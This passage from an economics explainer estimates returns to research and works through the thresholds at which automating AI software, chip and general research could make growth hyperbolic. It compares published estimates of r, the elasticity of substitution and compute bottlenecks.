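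In *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), the blogger Bayesian Investor argues against Jones and Tonetti that the elasticity, which a later version of their paper sets at 0.2, stops mattering once the weak links are no longer human labour. Bayesian Investor expects robots to do general-purpose labour about as well as people around 2030, and growth to reach at least 30% a year by 2040. The historical data end between 2017 and 2023, so they include little of the recent progress in AI systems that learn many kinds of task.

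The first point is correct within the model, since the human term disappears from the formula for R when f reaches one. The date is much harder to defend, because it depends on physical work following the same pattern of progress as cognitive benchmarks. The examples Jones and Tonetti give of lasting human work are mostly physical or social: calming a patient with dementia at night, rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class. Some of these tasks may not matter for growth. If people were left only with tasks that neither research nor the production of machines required, those tasks would not slow the loop.

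The deciding factor for research is therefore whether people keep any task that is essential to producing new ideas. Korinek and Suh note that society may also reserve some work for people even when machines could do it, such as the work of judges and lawmakers. Requiring a person to approve every experiment would limit research just as a technical obstacle would, unless each person could approve ever more experiments.

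The returns to research, r, matter just as much. Jones and Tonetti's two simulations have the same weak links, but r is about 0.6 in one and about 1.3 in the other, and growth explodes in the baseline only in the second. If r were 0.32 and α still 0.36, the loop gain would be 0.5, and population growth of 1% a year would produce long-run growth in income per person of just 1% a year.

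## What do measurements say about the size of each term?

Published estimates of the returns to research, r, run from about 0.25 to 0.6 for the whole US economy. For AI software, most central estimates are above 1, but their error ranges extend well below 1. Nearly all of these estimates come from comparing how fast a technology improved with how fast the research effort behind it grew.

In the standard model, steady growth of knowledge satisfies g_A = (λ/β) g_R. Dividing by g_R gives

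r = λ/β = g_A/g_R

so two growth rates are enough for a first estimate. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, give them for the United States between 1948 and 2014. Total factor productivity rose by 1.41% a year and research effort by 5.15%, which makes r about 0.27.

Total factor productivity is the part of output that the quantities of labour and capital do not explain, and economists use it to measure A. Because it is a residual, every error in measuring output, labour or capital ends up in it. In China from 1978 to 2004, total factor productivity grew by 3.6% a year according to one dataset and by roughly zero according to another, so r could be substantial or nil depending on which dataset is used.

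### Counting researchers by what they cost

Research effort is no easier to measure. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) estimates it from US investment in intellectual property, which is mostly research and development but also covers software, music, books and films. Dividing that investment by the average earnings of men with at least four years of college gives the number of researchers the money could have hired. This number rose 23-fold between the 1930s and the 2000s. Productivity growth ended somewhat lower than it began, so growth per researcher fell by a factor of 41.

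To get β from this, they set λ to one. Growth per researcher is then g_A/R = θ A^(−β), which falls β times as fast as knowledge rises. Growth per researcher fell by about 5.3% a year while productivity rose by about 1.5%, so β is 3.4 and r is 0.29. In the version published in 2020, β is 3.1 and r is 0.32, the value Erdil and Besiroglu use in the combined-returns inequality.

The same method gives very different results for single technologies.

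| What improved | β (with λ = 1) | r |
|---|---|---|
| US productivity | 3.4 | 0.29 |
| Transistors per chip | 0.2 | 5 |
| Corn yields | 4.5–7.2 | 0.14–0.22 |
| Soybean yields | 3.8–6.3 | 0.16–0.26 |
| Wheat yields | 3.7–6.8 | 0.15–0.27 |
| Sales of listed companies | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| Employment at listed companies | 1.8 | 0.6 |

The ranges for crops cover two versions of each estimate. Cotton is missing because its two versions disagree even about the sign of β.

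Growth per researcher fell by about 7% a year in chips, faster than in the economy as a whole. But chips have the lowest β because transistor density rose by 35% a year, so the decline per doubling of density was small. With r = 5, each doubling of density takes only 15% more researchers than the last, while with r = 0.32, each doubling of productivity takes almost nine times as many. Bloom and colleagues think chip research expanded so quickly because computing is useful almost everywhere, which made it worth paying for ever more researchers.

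An r of 5 for transistor density has to be converted before it can be used in the combined-returns inequality, where A is the factor by which technology multiplies output. Doubling the number of transistors in a computer does not double its value. If output rose only with the tenth root of transistor density, for example, the returns to chip research in terms of output would be 5 × 0.1 = 0.5.

### The ratio without its parts

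Dividing growth rates gives the ratio λ/β but not λ or β separately. In a robustness check, Bloom and colleagues set λ to 0.75 instead of 1. Growth per unit of research input then falls by 4.1% a year instead of 5.3%, which lowers β from 3.4 to about 2.6. Because λ and β fall by nearly the same proportion, r is still 0.29.

To separate λ from β, we would need years in which knowledge and research effort moved differently. If both grow at steady rates, a higher β can exactly cancel a higher λ, and many pairs of values fit equally well. The US series come close to this case, with a correlation of 0.974. Erdil and colleagues calculate that 67 years of data give about as much information for telling λ and β apart as three independent observations would.

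Their best fit is λ = 1.33 and β = 5.42, with standard errors of 0.82 and 2.51. The ratio λ/β is estimated much more precisely, at 0.25 with a standard error of 0.06, as long as λ is positive. But a test of whether λ could be zero gives a p-value of 0.13, so these two series alone do not show that research effort affected US productivity at all. Most economists believe it did, but they have to rely on other evidence, such as the history of particular inventions.

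Stockfish, an open-source chess engine, provides a better test. Its developers improve it through small changes that they test on a shared platform, and Erdil and colleagues use the number of tests per day as research input. They measure A by how much less computing the program needs to play equally well. The two series did not rise in step, so the exponents can be estimated separately and fairly precisely, at λ = 0.39 and β = 0.48. This gives r = 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15, so the true value could easily be 1.

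The simple ratio would have been badly wrong here. Stockfish's efficiency rose by 55% a year and the number of tests by 23%, which gives an r of 2.4, but the ratio is valid only for steady growth. On the fitted values, a 23% annual rise in tests can sustain progress of only about 19% a year, far below Stockfish's 55%. Developers may also run more tests when they have promising ideas, in which case both methods would attribute some of the ideas' effect to testing.

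### Research that someone else did

A field also benefits from research that nobody counts as its own. Bloom and colleagues wanted to include the falling price of light, but could not work out whose research to count. Better generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs all contributed, and they came from different industries.

Such spillovers can bias r in either direction, depending on what the estimate is for. Suppose a technology improves by 60% a year and depends equally on research inside its field, which grows by 50% a year, and research elsewhere, which grows by 20%. Counting only the field's own research gives an r of 60/50 = 1.2. Total research input grows by the average of the two rates, 35%, so the returns to all research are 1.7. But if only the field's own research expands, half of the input doesn't grow and the returns are 0.86.

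The relevant number is 1.7 if AI speeds up research everywhere, but 0.86 if it speeds up only this field. In the second case, the feedback loop is too weak, although the naive estimate made it look strong enough.

Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, see this problem in AI. Language models use residual connections, which let signals skip layers of a network and owe a lot to work on computer vision. AI companies also draw on academic research, where staff and computing power have probably grown more slowly than in the companies. Leaving academia out would therefore make the measured r too low. They also mention the counterargument that ideas from outside the big companies may matter less because they often fail at the companies' scale.

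### Are ideas harder to find, or growth?

Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) object in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* that slow growth despite more research doesn't necessarily mean ideas are getting harder to find. Regulation, weaker competition or a change in how ideas spread between firms could also slow growth. They therefore use census records on all US firms with employees to examine the link from research to patents separately from the link from patents to growth.

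Patents per dollar of research, adjusted for inflation, rose between 1977 and 2017. In the late 1970s, a firm that spent 1% more on research obtained about 0.26% more patents; by the 2010s it obtained 0.48% more. Firms whose stock of patents grew faster also had faster growth in sales per worker, and this link did not weaken, but the growth that remained after accounting for each firm's own patents fell.

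Older studies found that patents per researcher had fallen, and Fort and colleagues find a similar decline among publicly traded companies. But those companies hold a shrinking share of patents, so they no longer represent other companies well.

If the other factors explain much of the slowdown, then the estimate of β is too high and the estimate of r is too low. But the patent evidence does not settle this, because β describes the growth rate of productivity. If each patent adds the same absolute amount to knowledge, a steady flow of patents raises the growing stock by a shrinking percentage. Bloom and colleagues acknowledge that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" would in some ways be a more accurate title for their paper. The disagreement is partly about what counts as an idea, and patents cover only some ideas.

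Estimates of r can also be corrected for changes in researchers' average ability. As a profession expands, it may have to recruit less talented people. Ekerdt and Wu (2024), cited by Fort and colleagues, show that this lowers research productivity temporarily. Dividing research spending by an average wage misses the effect because it treats new recruits as if they had average ability. Allowing for the fall in average ability raises r for the US economy to about 0.6, roughly twice the usual value.

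### Capital's share in research

The inequality also depends on ξ, capital's exponent in research. If laboratories buy inputs in competitive markets and minimize their costs, capital's share of their budget equals the percentage by which research input rises when capital rises by 1%. Multiplying this share by λ gives ξ.

Ho and Whitfill guess that computing power, or compute, accounts for 59% to 75% of AI companies' research spending, with a central value of 67%. Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson (2024) found that research in deep learning, the technique behind today's AI systems, depends more on capital than US research in general does.

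The share ξ need not stay constant as capital accumulates. *R&D Capital and the Idea Production Function* (Growiec, McAdam and Mućk, 2023) estimates how easily equipment could replace people in US research between 1968 and 2019, with research output measured by patent applications. It finds an elasticity of substitution of 0.7 to 0.8, which makes the two gross complements, so ξ would fall if equipment grew much faster than the number of researchers.

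For AI companies, this elasticity is much less certain. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, collected a small dataset on compute and research staff at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They fitted two models to it and got conflicting estimates of how well one input can replace the other.

### The inequality with today's values

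Growth is hyperbolic only if α + ξ/β exceeds one. Erdil and Besiroglu's labour exponent of 0.6 corresponds to a capital exponent of α = 0.4. With this α, the economy-wide estimates give the following values for the sum.

| Capital's share in research | r = 0.32 | r = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 40%, as in the rest of the economy | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| 67%, as at AI companies | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| 100%, all research automated | 0.72 | 1.00 |

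Without further automation, the inequality does not hold. If capital's share in research is 40%, r would have to exceed 1.5, which is far above any estimate for the whole economy. This fits the historical record, since growth in rich countries has been steady or slowing even though they reinvest a large part of their output.

Correcting for researchers' ability matters more once machines do all the research, because the correction raises r to exactly the threshold for that case.

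### Estimates for AI software

Research on AI software has the most obvious feedback, because its product can do more of the research. Erdil and colleagues estimated r for two areas of AI and two older kinds of software. They measured research input by counting the people who published papers on each subject.

| Software | Time for efficiency to double | Central estimate of r | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
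| Computer vision | 9 months | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 11 months | 1.6 | 0.5–3.7 |
| Solvers for logic problems | 2 years | 3.5 | 1.3–6.9 |
| Linear programming | 6.3 years | 1.1 | 0.2–3.1 |

Each row is estimated from a single average rate of progress and broad assumptions about which values were plausible beforehand. We can't test whether the model fits with only one rate. The rate also doesn't determine r, because a fast-moving subject may attract authors quickly too.

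Ho and Whitfill applied the same approach to language models, using the number of papers as the input. Their central estimate was also above 1, and higher than for computer vision or reinforcement learning, but the uncertainty was large.

Papers are a poor measure of what AI companies do, so a second method uses data from OpenAI. Between 2022 and 2025, its spending on compute grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold, which are continuous growth rates of 1.3 and 0.85. With compute weighted by two thirds and staff by one third, research input grew at a rate of 1.15. Software progress cut the compute needed to train an equally capable language model about threefold a year, a continuous rate of 1.1. Dividing 1.1 by 1.15 gives an r of 0.96, which is just below the threshold, whereas the estimates from papers were above it.

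That figure applies when staff and compute grow together. If the number of researchers grew at the same rate but compute stayed fixed, input would rise a third as fast. The returns would then be 0.32, which happens to match the figure for the US economy. Ho and Whitfill conclude that fixed compute would push all their estimates below 1, including those from papers. This assumes an elasticity of substitution of one between staff and compute. If compute is harder to replace than that, the effective returns fall further as the number of researchers grows.

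Eth and Davidson give higher estimates of r in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They start from estimates like those in the table and raise them to account for two kinds of progress that training efficiency doesn't measure. Improvements made after a model's main training might double r, and new abilities, as opposed to old ones achieved with less compute, might double it again. Their best guess is 1 to 4, or 0.5 to 2 if hardware stays constant. Both doublings are judgements, and without them the case for an r well above 1 is much weaker.

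### How fast does AI software improve?

All these estimates depend on the rate of software progress, which is disputed. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* collects estimates for language models. The threefold annual gain comes from a 2024 paper by Ho and colleagues. In 2025, another paper led by Ho put it at sixfold, with ranges from twofold to fiftyfold across families of models. The Epoch AI article settles on tenfold, with an 80% range from twofold to fiftyfold, though its author admits that this estimate might change from day to day.

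Putting these rates into the calculation for OpenAI shows how much rides on them.

| Annual gain in software efficiency | r, compute and staff both growing | Returns with compute fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| 3-fold | 0.96 | 0.32 |
| 6-fold | 1.6 | 0.52 |
| 10-fold | 2.0 | 0.67 |
| 50-fold | 3.4 | 1.1 |

Epoch AI expects that replacing threefold progress a year with tenfold would raise r several-fold. In this calculation r only doubles, because three years of threefold progress give about the same total gain as a year and a half of tenfold progress. With compute fixed, efficiency would have to improve more than 30-fold a year to bring the returns above 1. The table also keeps input growth at its 2022–2025 level, so rates of progress measured in other years don't strictly belong in it.

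A more serious objection is that some of the measured progress may not come from research. An innovation can save a larger fraction of compute in a large training run than in a small one. As companies train larger models, they therefore save more from the same idea, even if nobody discovers anything new.

Epoch AI describes experiments that compared the transformer, the network design behind current language models, with an older design called an LSTM. The transformer needed 6.3 times less compute than the LSTM at the smaller of two training scales and 26 times less at a scale thirty times larger. Extrapolating to a training run of 10^23 operations, still far smaller than today's largest, gives a saving of more than 20,000-fold for a modern transformer, most of it from two innovations. If this is typical, some of the measured progress came from bigger training runs, so dividing all of it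 by research effort makes r too high.

The extrapolation covers about five orders of magnitude, though, and it cannot explain why models also improved in periods when training compute grew little. Epoch AI attributes much of that improvement to better training data, including data that other models generate. It is unclear whether better data also depend on scale. The author concludes that a software-driven explosion is less likely than it seemed, but does not rule it out.

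### From human researchers to AI

Even a perfect estimate of r would describe human researchers, and AI researchers differ from them in ways that could make the returns higher or lower.

Falling average ability is the clearest case. As a profession grows, it has to recruit less talented people, but a company can run many equally able copies of the same AI model. Eth and Davidson estimated in early 2025 that the hardware needed to train a leading model at the time could run hundreds of thousands of copies of it. For AI researchers, the corrected economy-wide value of 0.6 is therefore a better starting point than 0.32.

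However, identical copies may duplicate each other's work more than people do, which would lower λ. A thousand copies of one model may all choose the same experiment, while scientists with different training will try different things. Good coordination could offset this, since copies can divide up the work and share results faster than people can.

A company could also use its computing power to run one larger system instead of many small ones. The idea production function doesn't represent this choice, because R counts researchers regardless of how intelligent they are. Ho and Whitfill point out that infinitely many copies of GPT-2, a 2019 language model that could barely stay on topic, would arguably achieve little. A system twice as intelligent might be worth far more than two copies, which would raise r. But intelligence has plausibly grown much more slowly than software efficiency, so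 using it as the measure of output would lower r. Nobody has good data on how many extra copies a given gain in intelligence is worth.

The estimates also come from periods when research effort grew slowly, by about 5% a year in the US data. Automation could multiply research effort a thousandfold in a few years, and the equation would then predict enormous progress almost at once. Ho and Whitfill think this is implausible, since experiments take time and some discoveries depend on earlier ones. An exponent that fits slow growth may be much too high for a sudden jump in research effort.

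Hardware grew during the period that the software estimates cover, which made experiments cheaper. Eth and Davidson note that each new scale of computing may also have opened up easy discoveries that nobody could have made before. If the amount of hardware were fixed, researchers would exhaust the easy discoveries at that scale, and β could be higher than the historical data suggest.

Ho and Whitfill argue that more statistical work on the same data will not resolve these questions, and call for experiments. A laboratory could randomly assign compute budgets to researchers and measure how much less those with smaller budgets discover. It could also test whether innovations that work in small training runs work in large ones, or hold the algorithms constant and measure how much of the progress comes from data. The first experiment would directly measure compute's exponent, which so far has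 been estimated from a guess about budgets. The scaling tests would be expensive because only a company with enough compute to train a leading model could run them at that size.

### How much research does AI do now?

*Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Benjamin Jones, 2025) uses a task model to show what such a measurement would need. In the model, AI's effect on a field depends on the share of research tasks it does, how productive it is at them, and how strongly the remaining tasks limit overall progress.

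The figures that AI companies publish about code written by AI are mainly evidence about the first of these, and only for programming. Programmers' own impressions are evidence about the second. Several AI researchers told Eth and Davidson that GitHub Copilot, an early tool that completes code as people type, had about doubled their productivity while programming. If programming took half of a researcher's time and nothing else sped up, the researcher would finish a project in three quarters of the time, so output would rise by a third. If programming took no time, output would double.

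Demirer, Musolff and Yang found the same kind of gap in 2026. AI raised programmers' coding activity far more than it raised the number of software releases. People still have to decide what to build, review the code and make sure the parts work together. The finding concerns software in general, where a release may also wait for customers or a marketing plan, so AI research could lose less of the gain. But it is a reason not to infer the automated share of research from the amount of code that machines write.

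The loop also requires output to pay for the machines. At OpenAI and Anthropic, outside investors covered much of the cost of compute up to 2025, because the companies spent more than they earned. Google could use its advertising profits. So reinvested AI revenue did not cause the rapid growth of research compute in those years.

Investors' money is part of the economy's output, so it can substitute for revenue for a while, but it can't grow much faster than output forever. Compute spending that started at 0.1% of an economy's output and grew as fast as OpenAI's, 3.7-fold a year, would exceed the economy's entire output in less than six years. Before then, either spending growth has to slow or AI has to raise output enough to pay for it.

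## What changes when the researchers are software running on chips?

A company can get more AI researchers by buying more compute, or by improving its software so that the chips it already owns run more of them. If a model needs half as much computation to do the same work, the same data centre can run twice as many copies. With most other machines, such as lathes, a better design doesn't improve the ones already in the factory.

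As before, let M be the amount of AI labour, where one unit does as much work as one person. Then

M = S C

where C is compute, here the number of calculations per second that the chips can perform, and S is software efficiency, the amount of work that AI gets done with each unit of compute.

### Better software on the same chips

Suppose AI does all the research on AI software and the stock of chips stays fixed. In the idea production function, S takes the place of the knowledge stock A, and M takes the place of research input R:

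g_S ∝ S^(−β) M^λ = S^(λ−β) C^λ

Because C is constant, this is the power-law equation again, with ε = λ − β. Software efficiency grows hyperbolically if λ exceeds β, that is, if r_S, the returns to software research, exceeds one.

The threshold is the same as in the economy where people build machines that do the research, but this loop runs faster. New software can run on existing chips almost as soon as it is ready, so there is hardly any of the lag that slowed the loop through capital. Software also improves much faster. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, knowledge now growing at 2% a year would take 500 years to reach infinity even without a lag, while software whose efficiency now triples every year would take nine.

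A loop below the threshold could still produce large gains. If λ were 0.4 and β 0.5, r_S would be 0.8 and progress would slow from the start. But software whose efficiency was initially tripling every year would still improve about 1,700-fold over the next ten years.

Increasing the number of chips at a constant growth rate doesn't change the threshold, because it works like population growth in the standard models. With r_S = 0.8, software efficiency would end up growing at four times the rate of compute, which is fast but steady. If r_S is below one, growth can become hyperbolic only if the growth of compute speeds up, which requires AI to help produce the compute.

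### Two loops through the chips

Compute depends on how many chips there are and how good they are:

C = h Q

Here Q is the stock of chips, measured by what it cost in constant dollars, and h is the amount of compute that a dollar buys.

AI can raise Q by doing work that adds to output, which then pays for more chips. This chip-production loop is the one most similar to the loop from output to machines in earlier sections. Robots also have to build the factories, or human labour will limit the loop. AI can raise h by designing better chips and better equipment for making them. This chip-technology loop needs no extra spending on chips, but somebody still has to manufacture the new designs before they add any AI labour.

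*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, by Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, classifies explosions by which of these loops they need: software alone, software and chip technology, or software, chip technology and chip production. The first kind could be the fastest because it requires no construction.

### Adding up the loops

Putting the two equations together gives M = S h Q. AI labour is a product, so percentage gains in its three factors add up:

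g_M = g_S + g_h + g_Q

Davidson and colleagues build their condition for explosive growth on this structure. Suppose that AI does a share f of the tasks in each sector, with an elasticity of substitution of one between tasks, and that the number of people is constant. Now raise AI labour by 1% and follow what happens in each sector:

- **Software research.** Research input rises by f_S percent, so software eventually becomes f_S r_S percent more efficient.
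- **Hardware research.** For the same reason, a dollar eventually buys f_H r_H percent more compute.
- **Production.** The labour input to production rises by f_Y percent. This raises output by only f_Y (1−α) percent at first, but reinvestment multiplies the gain by 1/(1−α), so output ends up f_Y percent higher.
- **General research.** Knowledge in the rest of the economy rises by f_A r_A percent. Reinvestment multiplies this gain too, so output rises by f_A r_A/(1−α) percent.

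If people spend a constant share of output on chips, Q rises by the same percentage as output. The initial 1% of AI labour therefore leads to more than another 1% if

f_Y + f_S r_S + f_H r_H + f_A r_A/(1−α) > 1

If AI does no software or hardware research, this condition reduces to the earlier one for partial automation, f_Y + f_A r/(1−α) > 1. If AI does all of the software research and nothing else, it reduces to r_S > 1.

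Only the term for general research is divided by 1−α. Better software and better chips add to AI labour directly, whereas a better fertiliser first raises output, which must then be spent on chips.

The loops strengthen each other because the AI labour each one adds works in all of them. Suppose that, through the software loop, each 1% increase in AI labour leads to another 0.4%. With that loop alone, an initial 1% increase grows to 1 + 0.4 + 0.16 + … ≈ 1.67%. If the hardware loop also adds 0.4%, each 1% leads to another 0.8%, and the total is 5%. If each loop adds 0.6% instead, neither would make growth hyperbolic alone, but the two together would, because each 1% leads to another 1.2%.

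All this assumes that S is the same in every sector. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) considers the case where it differs. AI might become far better at narrow work that a computer can check, such as making an algorithm faster, without becoming much better at running a warehouse. The software term could then be large while the other three stayed small, and AI research would accelerate while the wider economy did not.

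### Why 13% could be enough

Davidson and colleagues take the returns to research from historical estimates like those in the previous section. Rounded values of r_S = 1, r_H = 5, r_A = 0.32 and 1−α = 0.6 reproduce their thresholds. If AI does the same share f of tasks everywhere, the condition becomes

f (1 + 1 + 5 + 0.32/0.6) = 7.53 f > 1

so f must exceed 13%. If AI works only in hardware research, the condition is 5f > 1, and the threshold is 20%.

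| Where AI does a share f of the tasks | Sum of the coefficients | Threshold for f |
|---|---|---|
| Everywhere | 7.53 | 13% |
| Software and hardware research | 6 | 17% |
| Hardware research only | 5 | 20% |
| Software research only | 1 | about 100% |
| Production and general research only | 1.53 | 65% |

The last row shows the threshold from the earlier model, which treated all research as one sector. Separating out AI software and chips cuts the threshold from 65% to 13%, and chips account for most of the drop.

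Bloom and colleagues' figures for transistor density imply the value of 5 for hardware. Converting it is less of a problem here than for general technology, because the number of AI workers a dollar of chips can run, which is what matters, should rise roughly in line with computing power. But the estimate covers all spending on chip research, including equipment. Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025) assumes that thinking makes up 60% of the input, which would lower r_H to 3. The threshold would then be 18% everywhere and 33% in hardware research alone. If r_H were only 1, the threshold everywhere would be 28%.

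Davidson, Halperin and colleagues write in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* that automating a task in hardware research matters about ten times as much as automating one in final goods production. But the coefficients above give a factor of five for hardware research and about ten for general research.

Growth would speed up well before the threshold. Davidson and colleagues calculate that automating 8% of tasks everywhere would double the long-run growth rate of output. At 8%, each round of the loop produces about 60% as much as the one before. Just above the threshold, output might still take many decades to become infinite.

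The low thresholds depend heavily on the assumption that no task is a bottleneck. If tasks are complementary, automating a fixed 13% of them would not produce an explosion, because the automated share would have to keep rising.

### A singularity in six years

Davidson and colleagues also simulate the model, using recent trends in AI progress to set its speed. The table also gives the four-term sum for each case, calculated from the rounded returns above.

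| Automated tasks | Four-term sum | Time to infinite output |
|---|---|---|
| 15% everywhere | 1.13 | about 16 years |
| 20% everywhere | 1.51 | about 9 years |
| All software research, 5% elsewhere | 1.33 | about 6 years |

(The text of the paper swaps the 16 and the 9, but the caption of its figure has them in this order, and more automation should bring the earlier date.)

Growth explodes first in the case with full software automation, although that case does not have the highest sum. The sum determines whether growth is hyperbolic, but the date of the explosion also depends on the speed of each loop. Software efficiency has been rising several-fold a year, so a loop that runs mainly through software starts with a much higher growth rate than one that runs mainly through factories.

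Without the 5% automation in the rest of the economy, the sum would be about 1, which is the threshold. That automation adds 0.33, three quarters of it from hardware research.

These dates illustrate the mechanism but are poor forecasts. The simulation uses unrealistic investment rates, and the speed of the chip-production loop depends directly on how much of its output the economy invests. The simulation also leaves out bottlenecks, so people can keep doing 95% of the work outside software research without slowing anything down.

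### Software research alone is near the threshold

The software loop could finish before the slower loops contribute much, so it deserves separate attention. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models this loop, assuming that the number of chips and people is fixed and that tasks are complementary.

In this model, AI has to become both more efficient, getting more work out of each chip on the tasks it can already do, and more capable, doing a larger share of the tasks. Efficiency gains act like growth in the population of AI researchers, but if capability doesn't improve too, the tasks that only people can do limit progress. If only capability improves, the same amount of AI labour is spread over more tasks. The capability condition is the earlier speed condition for complementary tasks, and the efficiency condition is r_S > 1.

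Tadepalli estimates that efficiency has been improving about 2.5-fold a year, a continuous rate of 0.92, based mainly on how quickly the compute needed to reach a given score on a science test has fallen. The number of AI researchers depends on the compute needed to run an AI model, and this estimate comes closer to measuring that than most earlier ones, which measure training compute. Dividing 0.92 by 0.86, the growth rate of staff at AI companies, gives an r_S of 1.07, with a 95% range from 0.45 to 2.52.

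For capability, the corresponding ratio is 3.45, with a range from 0.60 to 8.22. This estimate uses tests by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR measures a task's length by how long a skilled person needs to do it, and the length of task that AI completes half the time has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli attributes 46% of that growth to software and assumes that each doubling lets AI take over 60% of the remaining research work. The 60% comes from the lengths of 96 test tasks, so its accuracy depends on how closely those tasks resemble the work inside an AI company.

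Tadepalli draws all the inputs at random from their plausible ranges and finds that both conditions hold in 49% of draws, but warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion. In another 37% of draws, only efficiency falls short. The rate of efficiency progress alone accounts for 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than all the other inputs combined. An explosion occurs in 85% of the draws in the fastest fifth of efficiency progress and in none of those in the slowest fifth.

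The model leaves out the compute that researchers use for experiments, which also affects the estimate of r_S. Dividing by the growth of staff alone credits people with all the progress, although research compute was growing faster than staff. Dividing instead by the combined growth rate of staff and compute, which Ho and Whitfill's figures for OpenAI imply was 1.15, would lower r_S from 1.07 to 0.80.

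Cunningham and colleagues study the same loop by asking how much a better model speeds up research. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Multiplying software efficiency by e, or about 2.7, adds roughly 6.5 points. If the returns to research are 1, each point must raise research effort by 1/6.5, or about 15%, for progress to keep accelerating without growth in other inputs.

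Recent models fell short of that. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. At that time, AI's effect on programmers' productivity was hard to distinguish from zero. In a later survey, Anthropic's engineers estimated that AI made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think even this is very likely too high, because engineers probably overestimate the gain and because their labour is only one input to research.

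But the comparison depends on how fast software improves. Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency and research input both triple every year, so the returns are 1. If efficiency rose tenfold a year, the highest estimate they list, the returns would be 2.1 and the threshold would fall to 7% per point, below the 9% gain. The gain per point is also changing. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute going to AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is not yet strong enough to sustain acceleration, but is getting stronger.

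### Experiments need chips too

AI research is largely experimental. To find out whether a change to a training method works, researchers usually have to train models with and without it, and that takes compute. If the number of chips stayed fixed, a million more AI researchers might spend most of their time waiting to run experiments.

Whitfill and Wu work out what this does to the software loop when AI can replace human researchers completely but the number of chips is fixed. The answer depends on σ, which is now the elasticity of substitution between thinking and compute for experiments:

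- If σ is above 1, thinking can replace experiments, and the condition is still r_S > 1.
- If σ is exactly 1, r_S times thinking's share of research input must exceed 1. With a share of one third, r_S would have to be above 3.
- If σ is below 1, experiments put a ceiling on research input. Growth can then become hyperbolic only if β is negative, so that ideas get easier to find. In that case a fixed team of people could also have produced an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

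The two conflicting estimates of σ come from how AI companies divided their spending as prices changed. Between 2014 and 2024, compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies spent a growing share of their research budgets on it. Buyers shift their spending toward something that gets cheaper when it is a good substitute for the alternative, so the first estimate of σ is high, at 2.58.

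But a useful experiment may have to be nearly as large as the company's biggest training run. Those runs grew so fast that each experiment became more expensive relative to wages, even though compute got cheaper. The companies still spent a larger share of their budgets on experiments, as they would if experiments were indispensable. Under this assumption about experiment size, the estimated σ is −0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, more thinking would achieve nothing without more experiments.

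The data cannot show which of the two versions is right. There are only 27 observations, one per company and year. Whitfill and Wu had no series for research compute, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute, based on one reported figure for OpenAI in 2024. An error in this ratio would bias the estimates only if the true ratio changed over time. This problem is worse for the second version, because the assumption forces the number of large experiments to be constant.

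The conclusion of *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) depends on the same uncertainty. Nobody knows whether experiments need proportionally more compute as the largest training runs grow. If they do, the limited data suggest that software alone cannot produce an explosion.

### How low is the ceiling?

Even if σ is below one, the ceiling may be high enough to leave room for a large acceleration. If compute's current share of research input is c, then unlimited thinking with fixed compute can multiply the pace of research by at most

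(1/c)^(σ/(1−σ))

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses this formula with c set to one half. The last column sets c to two thirds, Ho and Whitfill's central guess for compute's share of research spending at AI companies.

| Elasticity σ | Maximum speed-up, compute's share one half | Maximum speed-up, compute's share two thirds |
|---|---|---|
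| 0.5 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 0.71 | 6 | 2.8 |
| 0.83 | 32 | 7.6 |
| 0.91 | 1,024 | 58 |
| 1 | no limit | no limit |

A well-known estimate of the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in US manufacturing is about 0.7. If the same value held for AI research, a software explosion would hardly get started. Research could become at most three to six times as fast, and would then slow down again as ideas got harder to find.

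Forethought argues that the manufacturing figure is too low for AI research. Such estimates usually come from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varies by a factor of about two, while a software explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude. Estimates also tend to be higher over longer periods, because firms find new methods that suit the inputs they have, and fast AI workers could reorganise their research quickly. Finally, the estimates measure the effect of adding workers but leave out the effect of smarter ones. Eight AI researchers gave a median guess that progress would be six times faster if everyone at a company were as good as its best researcher instead of its median one.

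Forethought also doubts the implied speed limits. Unlimited superintelligent researchers could choose better experiments, stop unpromising ones early, run smaller ones and remove waste throughout the system, so a maximum speed-up below 10 seems implausible. Forethought therefore estimates that σ is probably between 0.83 and 1. This estimate is sensitive to compute's share, since a maximum speed-up of 10 corresponds to a σ of 0.77 if the share is one half but 0.85 if it is two thirds.

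Within the preferred range, Forethought expects bottlenecks to matter little early on, though they would still make some difference. With a thousand times as much thinking and compute's share at one half, research would go 32 times as fast if σ were 1, but only 10 times as fast if σ were 0.83.

Another reply, probably the most important, is that experiments also use software. If an algorithm becomes twice as efficient, a company can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability on the same chips. The efficiency gain then doubles both thinking and experiments, so research input doubles whatever the value of σ, and the condition is again r_S > 1.

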